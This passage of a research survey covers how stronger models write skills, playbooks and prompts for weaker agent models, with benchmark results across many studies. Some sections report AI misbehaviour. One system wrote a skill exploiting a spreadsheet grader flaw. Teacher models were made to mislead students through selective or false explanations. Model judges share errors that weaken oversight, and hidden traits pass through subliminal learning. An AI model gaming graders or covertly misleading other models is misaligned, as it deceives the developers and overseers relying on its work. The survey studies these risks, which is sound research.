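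Ni and colleagues started from the same Anthropic spreadsheet skill, which had raised Qwen3.5-122B's pass rate from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's from 19.0% to 9.7%. After each model revised the skill using its own runs, the larger model's pass rate rose to 69.8% and the smaller model's to 29.7%. Of the larger model's proposed edits, 55% mentioned recalculating formulas and 43% mentioned reopening the file to check the target cells. Skill Transfer's diagnoser had recommended nearly the same checks after studying a stronger model's run. A model can evidently work out this procedure on its own, at least if it sometimes succeeds and can inspect its output.

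Access to the files changed the diagnoses. Ni and colleagues reviewed 33 failures that a second analyst had diagnosed from the log alone, and the two analysts clearly disagreed on 18 of them. When the log contained a parsing error message, the log-only analyst blamed it 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the analyst with file access.

Ni and colleagues also ran EvoSkill with Qwen3.5-122B on the same test tasks. It scored 59.5% in one agent framework and 33.5% in another. Because changing the framework moved the score by 26 points, a lead of a few points over EvoSkill is weak evidence that another method is better.

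Successful runs seem to matter, whoever produces them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had a model write skills from sets of runs with different shares of successes. In all three domains they tested, sets containing only failures gave the worst skills. They also found that doing a task well and writing good guidance for it are separate abilities. GPT-5.4 was the best of their models at spreadsheet tasks, but its skills for those tasks helped the least, with an average gain of 1.7 points. Skills from the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped the most, with a gain of 5.9 points. Skill Transfer uses the same model to do the task and write the guidance, so a developer could reasonably try a different model as the writer.

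*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a reference helps. The student model, Claude Haiku 5.5, acted as a customer service agent for a simulated bank. Either Haiku or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the student's skills. In one condition, the writer could read the training answers, including the tool calls a correct run should make, and in the other it saw only whether each attempt had passed.

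| Who wrote the skills | Writer saw the expected tool calls | Writer saw only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 46 of 93 | 33 of 93 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 48 of 93 | 41 of 93 |

With no skill, Haiku passed 26 of the 93 attempts. The expected tool calls amount to a reference procedure, and with them Haiku taught itself about as well as Sonnet taught it. Without them, its gain from teaching itself was about half its gain from Sonnet's teaching. These results come from a single run of each method on 31 test tasks, so the exact gains could easily change, but they suggest that a stronger teacher is most valuable when nobody has written down how to do the task.

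An earlier version of the same system exploited a flaw in the grader for a spreadsheet benchmark, which compared the values stored in the workbook without recalculating the formulas. The system wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the text of the formulas but never recalculate them, the opposite of what the other two methods taught. The researchers then changed the grader to recalculate every formula.

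### Missing steps and missing ability

Lan and colleagues say that how much the rules help depends on why the weaker agent fails. A rule can usually fix a procedural problem, such as not reopening a workbook to check it. It is unlikely to help an agent that reopens the workbook, finds the wrong total and still can't write a working formula, because that agent lacks the capability.

The results for the small Qwen models fit this distinction, since even the adapted skills left them far behind their teacher. But Lan and colleagues did not separate the remaining procedural failures from those beyond the students' ability, so the number of each is unknown. Calling a failure procedural just because a rule fixed it would also be circular. Repeated attempts without a skill offer some independent evidence. A student that passes a task once in three tries has the ability but uses it unreliably, while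 one that fails every time may lack either the ability or the instructions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, found many failures that fit neither description. They studied 103 pairs of a task and a human-written skill, chosen because the skill helped stronger models much more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model had violated a requirement that the skill already stated. This is awkward for the idea that weak models fail because skills leave steps implicit. Both things can be true of one skill, but adding a missing step won't help a model that ignores the steps already there. (Over all 607 tasks they tried, skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern by strength.)

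Rewriting the skills helped even when the strong model, Kimi-K3, had no runs to read. It received only the task, the skill and general guidance on how weak agents fail. The guidance was to put the task and the output location first, separate tools the agent can call from documents it can read, and give each requirement an action, a target and a test of completion. The average score of three weak models rose from 0.294 to 0.387, where 1 is perfect. When the weak models rewrote their own skills under the same conditions, the average fell to 0.271. So a stronger model can help without a reference run by putting existing instructions in a form the weaker model can use.

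The best form of advice varies from model to model. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, gave four Qwen3 models the same advice at three levels of detail for a text game about household chores. The two largest models did best with the most detailed version. Qwen3-8B solved 32.1% of the tasks with no advice and fewer with any of the three versions. After a stronger model had repeatedly rewritten the advice, using Qwen3-8B's failures and a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, Qwen3-8B solved 57.9%. Lan and colleagues object that such profiles are largely unavailable for closed models. Comparing runs has the practical advantage of not needing them.

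In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents using the rewritten skill still made some mistakes, even though it stated the right procedure. They edited a script and never reran it, repeated a call that had already failed, or stopped before writing the output file. When a task had several constraints, they sometimes met only the one that the skill emphasised, so stressing one rule can lead an agent to neglect another. Developers may do better to have the surrounding software enforce such steps, for example by rejecting any workbook that the agent hasn't recalculated.

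## When rules carry over to other models and tasks

A rule written from one model's failures should help other models too if it describes the task rather than only correcting a habit of that model. In Concept Distillation, rules written for GPT-3.5 also helped several other models. In Skill Transfer, skills repaired for weaker agents also raised the stronger agent's score. But both papers tested transfer only within the same kind of task, and neither changed the conditions in which the agent worked.

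In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) varied the model, the domain and the working conditions. Their rules form a *playbook*, an operating procedure of about 300 to 700 words in the agent's prompt. They ran a smaller model repeatedly and collected the tasks it always failed or only sometimes passed. A teacher model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, wrote a playbook from those records and checked it on the smaller model. The researchers then gave the playbook, unchanged, to other models.

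### A playbook that helped other models more

The simplest test used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 50 steps to do a household chore, such as heating an egg and putting it on a counter. GPT-5.4 wrote a ten-rule playbook from Qwen2.5-7B's runs. The rules included finding the object before going to its destination, checking open surfaces before drawers, and not accepting a mug when the task requires a cup.

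The table gives the percentage of games solved in rooms that weren't in the training games. *Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

| Student | No playbook, temperature 0 | Change with playbook | No playbook, temperature 0.3 | Change with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | +9.3 | 27.6 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | +12.2 | 57.0 | +13.5 |
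| Qwen3-32B | 45.5 | +23.6 | 53.4 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.0 | +19.5 | 47.2 | +19.3 |

The model whose failures produced the playbook gained the least from it, so the rules must have captured something about the game. In one task, Qwen2.5-32B spent all 50 steps opening drawers and cabinets and never went to the microwave. With the playbook, it heated and delivered the egg in 10 steps. But some of the advice is narrow. One rule lists the most likely places to find things in this set of games, so it could help every model tested here without being useful in other settings.

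Lin and colleagues also compared the playbook with five worked examples of about the same total length, taken from the same model's successful runs. Qwen3-32B solved 107 of 148 games with the playbook (72.3%) and 91 with the examples (61.5%). The exact McNemar p is about 0.014, and the true difference could be from 3 to 19 points. But in TPD, principles worked better after the teacher turned them into examples. Lin and colleagues tried only one playbook and one set of examples, so their result doesn't show which form is better in general.

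### Customer service in three domains

On TAU2-Bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Lin and colleagues took playbooks from three sizes of Qwen2.5 in each domain and tried them on six students. They tested 135 combinations of playbook, student and domain, which they call routes.

If the playbooks had no real effect on any of the 135 routes, about seven routes would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so Lin and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 135 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/135, or about 0.0004, to count as significant. Only one route passed, in which a telecom playbook raised Qwen2.5-7B's telecom score by 9.7 points. Two drops of more than 9 points passed a less strict version of the correction. The other routes may well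 have had real effects, but their margins of error were often 5 points or more in each direction.

Lin and colleagues compared each playbook's effect in the domain it came from with its effect in the other two, using only the Qwen2.5 students. The average gain was 3.34 points in the matching domain and 1.62 in the others, a difference of 1.72 (95% interval 0.25 to 2.97). At face value, about half of the gain carried over to the other domains.

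One retail playbook suggests why, since most of its eight rules would suit any service desk, such as identifying the customer first, looking up an order before changing it and asking for confirmation. In one retail task, the instruction to look up the order raised the success rate from 56% to 88%. Other advice fits only its own domain. A telecom playbook led Qwen2.5-7B to send an airline customer a compensation certificate after a complaint, and success on that task fell from 62% to 12%. Lin and colleagues picked both tasks as illustrations, so neither is typical.

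They also checked whether a student does better with rules based on its own failures. For Qwen2.5-14B, a borrowed playbook scored highest in all three domains, but never by a clear margin over the student's own. In airline and in retail, the student's own playbook was clearly better than one of the two borrowed ones. A student's own failures may therefore be worth collecting, but a developer who doesn't have them yet can reasonably start with a borrowed playbook.

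### A placebo playbook

Adding a long checklist to a prompt might change an agent's behavior regardless of what the checklist contains. To test this, Lin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite three playbooks as *placebos*. Each placebo kept the original's approximate length, sections and checklist style, but replaced the specific procedures, tool names and order of actions with generic workflow advice.

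| Source of playbook | Student and domain | No playbook | Playbook | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, retail | Qwen2.5-14B, retail | 55.2% | 62.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, telecom | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 15.6% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | Qwen3-32B, retail | 72.4% | 60.8% | 70.7% |

The placebos changed scores by less than 2 points, while the real playbooks changed them by 7 to 12, so a longer prompt or a checklist format can't explain most of the change on these routes. That includes the drops in score, because the two students that did worse were apparently following the imported procedures.

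The placebo test doesn't identify which rules mattered, and three hand-picked routes are too few to show how often content matters across all 135 routes. The scores are also noisy. Qwen2.5-14B's unaided retail score is 55.2% here and 48.2% in the main results, and that 7-point difference is about as large as the playbook's gain.

### The same playbook with more room to work

One test on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of web research questions, changed how much text the agent could hold at once. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the playbook from runs with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, the playbook increased Qwen3-32B's tool calls by 12%. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the playbook increased the model's average number of tool calls from 10.4 to 24.7 but did not measurably improve its accuracy. The share of runs in which the model repeated an identical search rose from 17% to 39%. On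 a question about the age gap between two Olympic sisters, it submitted an answer after 3 tool calls under the smaller limit and made 100 under the larger one.

The playbook may have encouraged thorough searching, which the smaller limit had kept in check. But the move from one setting to another can't be the whole problem, because a new playbook written from Qwen3-32B's own failures raised the average further, to 36.1 calls, again with no clear gain in accuracy. The test covered only 50 questions, but it gives developers a good reason to track the number of calls along with accuracy.

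### A strong writer with a cheap test model

An optimiser such as GEPA normally tests every candidate prompt on the model that will use it, and those tests account for most of the cost. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the tests on a cheap model instead, such as GPT-4.1 nano. A strong model, such as Claude Sonnet 5, read the cheap model's failures and rewrote the prompt. They then gave the finished prompt, unchanged, to a more expensive model.

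In 36 of 48 comparisons across four tasks, the cheap search matched or beat a prompt that the expensive model had optimised for itself, serving as both writer and test subject. The cheap search's average advantage was 2.8% of the score, but this falls to slightly below zero if the more precise results are given more weight. These results suggest that the cheap search works about as well for much less money.

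The cheap search also had a better writer, so the comparison changes two things at once. Oved and colleagues separated the two on IFBench, which measures how well models follow instructions about the form of an answer. The scores below are for Claude Haiku 4.5 using each finished prompt.

| Model used for testing | Haiku 4.5 as writer | Sonnet 5 as writer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.5% | 54.6% |
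| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 56.0% |

The stronger writer added 15.1 points with the cheap test model and 9.0 with the expensive one. When Sonnet 5 was the writer, testing on Haiku instead of the cheap model added only 1.4 points and cost about nine times as much. The writer clearly mattered more than the test model, though these are averages of three runs on one benchmark, and the runs behind the 39.5% average varied widely.

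On GPT-4.1 nano itself, the prompts written by Haiku and Sonnet scored about the same, 41.2% and 40.2%. A developer who saw only these scores would have had no reason to prefer the prompt that later scored 15 points higher.

Oved and colleagues suggest that a cheap model fails wherever its instructions leave something out, so the writer has to spell everything out, and a stronger model can then use the extra detail. This resembles Lan and colleagues' idea that strong agents fill in steps that a skill omits. The prompts from the cheap searches were indeed typically 1.29 times as long as the others and used more words such as "must" and "never". But nobody varied explicitness alone, so something else may have made the prompts transfer.

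The method also needs a cheap model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise every candidate prompt scores zero. It can't help where the expensive model has little room to improve. On IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1% with the original prompt, 71.2% with a prompt optimised using Flash itself, and 69.7% with a prompt optimised using the cheap model.

### Chess prompts in every direction

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested moving prompts between many kinds of models, not only from weaker to stronger ones. The researchers optimised prompts for eight models on chess puzzles, using Gemini 3.5 Flash in the methods that needed a model to write the prompts. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other seven. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and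 stayed the same in 2.

If the 47 changes were independent coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. They aren't independent, because each prompt appears in seven pairings, so the evidence for a general benefit is weaker than that.

How well a prompt carried over to other models depended heavily on which model it was optimised for. Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, was one of the weakest players, but its prompt raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% with the best method, but that prompt lowered the scores of five of the other seven models.

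The contents of the prompts may explain this. The best method for Flash Lite produced prompts that were mostly example positions, while the best method for Jev wrote chess advice. If the transferred prompts were built the same way, the result would fit the ALFWorld comparison, where rules transferred better than examples. Lesort and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

Three models played up to ten moves from each of ten positions against the chess program Stockfish, to test whether better puzzle prompts led to better play. Two of them got checkmated less often with their optimised prompts, but the average quality of moves didn't clearly improve for any of the three. Advice about tactics may seldom apply in a game, because most positions don't have a winning tactic to find, as a puzzle does.

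### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

All three studies found that rules can help a model that had no part in producing them, and that a model's own optimised rules aren't reliably the best ones for it. In the chess study, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt and averaged 16.3% with the best method applied to DeepSeek itself.

The studies conflict over how risky it is to borrow rules. Oved and colleagues describe transfer from a cheaper model to a stronger one as reliable, with a worst result only 6.1% below the alternative. In the other two studies, however, a third of the chess pairings lost accuracy, and some playbooks lowered a student's score by more than 9 points. Different baselines explain part of this conflict. Oved and colleagues mainly compared a borrowed prompt with another optimised prompt, while the other two studies compared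 it with a plain prompt or no playbook. A borrowed prompt can match an optimised one even when both are worse than the original, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The baselines don't fully explain the results, though. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B six playbooks, including one drawn from the retail failures of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. All six lowered its retail score, by 4.7 to 9.5 points, but five of them raised its telecom score. Qwen3-32B already solved about 72% of the retail tasks but only 41% of the telecom ones, so the playbooks may have helped where it had room to improve and hurt where it didn't. The six retail comparisons also share one baseline, so a lucky set of unaided runs could make every playbook look harmful.

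### How many rules can a student follow?

Even a good rule does nothing if the student ignores it, and students follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them. That figure is out of date, because less than a year later Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that improvement on a new version of the test. Arize sells software to AI developers, so it isn't a neutral source. Including a given word is also among the easiest instructions to follow.

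Models manage far fewer rules when the rules are harder and every one must hold. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules for a short text, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. With *k* rules, the average share that the models followed was about

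share followed = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

With eight rules, this gives 41%, but the models followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Newer models may do better.

Vasileva found that a model's failures on different rules were nearly independent, so small failure rates compound. A student model that follows each rule 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of following all of ten rules, and about a 13% chance of following all of forty. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or try five times added only one or two to the number of rules they could follow.

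Longer lists gave similar results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with between 10 and 160 rules in four layouts. With 80 or more rules, no response from any model followed all of them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested an older, smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

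A teacher's list is usually less demanding than these tests because most of its rules apply only in certain situations. A given request might involve only three of a playbook's forty rules. But the student still has to work out which three, and real instructions are long. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

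### Why sound advice can make a small model worse

On ALFWorld, the ten-rule playbook helped Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0. At 0.3, the model's success rate in rooms that also appeared in the training games fell from 36.2% to 20.2%. It ran out of steps in 80% of games in those rooms, compared with 58% when it used the playbook at temperature 0. The larger models kept their gains with the same playbook. Perhaps the small model could carry out the procedure only while it kept to the most likely wording, and couldn't recover from a stray step.

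A shorter playbook did even more damage, so the number of rules doesn't fully explain the harm. GPT-5.4 had also written a dense six-rule version from the same runs, with 292 words instead of 698. At temperature 0.3 in the same rooms, this version lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 22.6 points. It gave Qwen2.5-32B almost no gain, although the long version had raised that model's score by 16.3 points. But a six-rule, 330-word playbook by Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4.9 points. Shortening a playbook therefore doesn't make it safe for a small model, because the wording matters too. A developer can find out whether a playbook works only by testing that exact text on the student model, at the temperature the model will use in practice.

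## What happens when the teacher is mistaken or misleading

Testing a playbook shows how it affects the student's performance on the tested cases. For everything else, the developer has to trust the teacher, and that trust depends on four assumptions.

- The teacher can do the task. If it can't, it will pass on its own errors. If it only looks competent because it has the answer key, its advice may depend on the key.
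- The teacher understands this student. Otherwise it may explain what the student already knows, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its hidden-word advice for Haiku, or set out a procedure the student can't carry out.
- The teacher pursues the goal its user intends. It might instead raise the score in a way the user would reject, as when EvoSkill wrote a skill that exploited a flaw in a spreadsheet grader, or it might mislead the student on purpose.
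- The checker doesn't share the teacher's blind spots. If it does, a wrong rule will look right to both.

Some direct evidence suggests that the first two can fail. In a training experiment in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a teacher that could see an outline of the solution tended to introduce shortcuts instead of correcting errors. It sometimes referred to the outline, which the student couldn't see.

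Models can also be bad at imagining a weak learner. In *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a model told to answer as students of low, middle and high ability got 83% of the questions from a Brazilian school-leaving exam right in all three roles. Real students at those levels got 22%, 39% and 61%. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher got back to the right answer less often when it had to continue from more of a student's wrong reasoning.

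### An early experiment

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tested the effects of a teacher that is weak, that understands the student more or less accurately, or that works against the student. Their main task was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. Normally the student wrote its own reasoning and then answered. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's reasoning, and the student only gave the answer. The explanations supplied facts without stating the answer. The teacher helped with one question at a time, which is simpler than writing general rules.

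The table shows the percentage of questions the student answered correctly.

| Student | Who explained | Student's own reasoning | Every question explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL, a larger model | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large, a smaller model | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B, a larger model | 61.1 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B, a smaller model | 77.6 | 69.1 |
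| Flan-T5-Large | People | 58.5 | 82.0 |

The larger teachers helped and the smaller ones did harm, because the teacher's explanation replaces the student's own. The human-written explanations show how much better the larger teacher could have done. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the receiving model in newer models, where evidence that helped a weak model could lower the accuracy of a competent one.

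### Choosing what to explain

Saha and colleagues then limited the share of questions the teacher could explain, so it had to choose where its help would do most good. It ranked the questions by

expected utility = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre

Here ĉ_pre is the teacher's estimate of the probability the student would assign to the right answer using its own reasoning, and ĉ_post is the same estimate when the student has the teacher's explanation. The teacher was given a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, then answered the new question as it predicted the student would. A predicted rise from 0.3 to 0.8 gave a utility of 0.5 and put the question near the top. A predicted fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gave a utility of −0.3, meaning the teacher predicted that the student would do better without the explanation.

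The next table gives the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large with Flan-T5-XL as its teacher. With no questions explained, the student scored 58.5%.

| Which questions the teacher explained | 20% explained | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Highest utility first | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Highest utility first, without the answer key | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
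| Highest utility first, with false explanations | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| Lowest utility first | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

The student scored 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions. Explaining the rest as well lowered the score back to 63%, because most of those explanations did no good or did harm. Even a smaller teacher, Flan-T5-Large, raised the larger Flan-T5-XL from 68.1% to 72.6% by explaining a carefully chosen 60% of the questions, but explaining a random 60% lowered the student's score.

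The 71% overstates what a model of the student can achieve, because the teacher needs the right answer to calculate the utility and so could avoid questions where its own explanation supported a wrong answer. When Saha and colleagues had the teacher use its own answers instead of the answer key, most of the advantage over random choice disappeared. A much stronger teacher kept more of it. Without the key, LLaMA-65B brought LLaMA-7B to 66.2% accuracy by choosing a fifth of the questions to explain, compared with 62.3% when the fifth was chosen at random. Modeling the student seems to help mainly when the teacher is usually right about the task.

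Saha and colleagues also had the teacher tailor its explanations to the student, using examples of human explanations that had corrected that student's answers. These explanations were shorter and simpler, but their effect on the student's accuracy was mixed. They raised it by about 1.5 points at two of the five budgets, made almost no difference at two others, and lowered it by 1.3 points when the teacher explained 80% of the questions. A test with the LLaMA models was inconclusive (p = 0.09).

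Another test was closer to using written rules. The researchers put ten example questions with LLaMA-65B's explanations in LLaMA-7B's prompt, then tested LLaMA-7B on new questions without further help. It scored 61.6%, compared with 57.9% when the examples had no explanations and 53.9% when they had LLaMA-7B's own explanations.

### Two ways to mislead a student

A *misaligned* teacher is one that pursues a goal its user doesn't intend. In the first of two versions that Saha and colleagues tried, the teacher kept its usual explanations but explained the questions with the lowest expected utility first. With 60% of the questions explained, the student's accuracy fell to 50.8%, which is chance on yes-or-no questions and about 8 points worse than having no teacher. Accuracy returned to 62.5% once every question had been explained, because the teacher could no longer choose which ones to leave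 out.

The second version kept the helpful choice of questions but gave false explanations. The teacher imitated correct explanations that the researchers had altered slightly to support the wrong answer. For the question of whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the altered explanation put the strawberries high up on a tree. The false explanations lowered the student's score by about 2 points compared with honest ones, but the student still did better than with no teacher.

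These results don't show that lies are nearly harmless, because Flan-T5-XL is a small model that had only a few examples of deception to copy, and many of the explanations it wrote were still helpful. The result about selection is more worrying for anyone who relies on inspecting a teacher's explanations. That teacher's explanations were no worse than before, but it offered them where its ordinary mistakes would do the most damage, so a person reading them one by one would have found no sign of bad faith.

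### Bad advice to current models

Newer models write much more persuasive falsehoods, and other models often act on them. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 24 tasks, such as finding a safe download among infected websites, picking the best deal among listings that included a scam, and choosing which code change to accept. GPT-5 had access to the best action and sent advice at every step, under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

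Without advice, the six models averaged between 67% and 74% success. Helpful advice raised success by 19.9 points on average, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks and 10 on the code changes. There were only four website tasks, so figures for single models are rough. But *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), an older experiment, found that weaker models are easier to persuade, and the student is usually the weaker model.

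The models could often recognize bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, every model rated harmful actions below zero on average and helpful ones above zero. The researchers then added software that used these ratings to decide when to follow the adviser. With this software, models given misleading advice succeeded about as often as they did without advice, and models given good advice kept most of the benefit. Developers could similarly have the student judge each of a teacher's rules against the current case, although this experiment did not test standing rules.

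*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured the effect of a single false argument. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote persuasive arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always got right. A short note naming the wrong option came before each argument. The note and argument raised Qwen's error rate from 1% to 67% when placed before the question, and to 40% when placed after the answer options. Putting them in the standing instructions rather than at the top of the user's message made little difference. Attributing the note to an authority made it more persuasive.

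A teacher's rules usually sit in the same place, before the question, and come from the developer. But they rarely name the answer to the case at hand, so a false rule would probably do far less damage than the 67% figure suggests. Ni also found that letting the model answer first gave some protection. A correct worked answer already in the prompt blocked about half of the false argument's effect. But having an earlier answer in the prompt also blocked good advice. When the first answer was wrong, a bare note giving the right one corrected it 80% of the time if the first answer was left out of the prompt and 23% of the time if it was included.

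Bad advice can also be hard to trace. In *XYEval* (2026), agents that failed after a misleading suggestion had usually followed it almost immediately, and some described it as their own idea. A teacher that later diagnoses errors from logs like these could blame the student's reasoning for an error that a rule caused.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A developer without an answer key will often ask another model to check the teacher's rules. That check is worth little if both models are wrong about the same things. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two very accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

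κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, with unrelated errors. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than unrelated errors would give. (The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.)

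Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or design.

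The problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With error rates of 8% and that correlation, when one judge is wrong, a second is wrong too almost 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ,

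effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three leading models from three companies gave about as much evidence as one and a half independent models would. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time, and adding them didn't improve on the three leading models' majority vote. A weak model could still help by raising doubts about a teacher's rule, as long as somebody can resolve those doubts.

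The reassuring calculation for a teacher that is wrong on 10% of questions also fails when the student shares the teacher's errors, because it assumed that their errors were unrelated. If the teacher gets ten of 100 questions wrong, one prompt might lead the student to the same ten wrong answers and no others. The student would then be 90% accurate and agree with the teacher on every question. With another prompt, the student might get those ten right and miss five different ones, which would make it 95% accurate but leave it agreeing with the teacher on only 85 questions. A developer who selects prompts by agreement with the teacher would keep the less accurate one.

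Using the same model as teacher and checker may add another bias. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether models are best at persuading their own kind and found this true of Claude Opus but not of models in general.

### Can the text carry a hidden trait?

The strongest reason to doubt that reading a teacher's rules is a sufficient check is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the same model on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed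 numbers with bad associations.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can do the same. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love dolphins, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on other subjects, and other models checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Training on these paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, but in those cases someone reading the text would have seen no sign of the teacher's preference.

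These results don't carry over directly to written rules. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains them with a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. According to the theorem, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided both started from the same weights. A student that only reads rules takes no training step, and a stronger teacher usually started from different weights. The experiments also used thousands of training examples, while a playbook has a few hundred words.

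Even in training, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, not when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. The risk still matters for a developer who later trains the student on the teacher's text.

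A trait can also pass between different models through data selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used existing pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The researchers kept the pairs where telling a model to be flattering, for example, increased its preference for the better answer. Training on these pairs made several different models more flattering. Although this method involves training, the result resembles that of Saha and colleagues because the harm came from the choice of material. A teacher makes a similar choice when it decides which failures to write rules for.

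### What a reader can find

People can catch many bad rules by reading them. Anyone can spot a memorised answer, conflicting instructions or a rule that covers a single case. In TPD, people removed wrong and confusing principles before the student saw them. Someone who knows spreadsheets would have questioned EvoSkill's instruction never to recalculate. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) lists defects that readers can find in skill files, including vague guidance, guidance too rigid to adapt, missing safeguards and text that could let outsiders slip instructions to the agent. It is not yet known how much each defect hurts an agent's performance.

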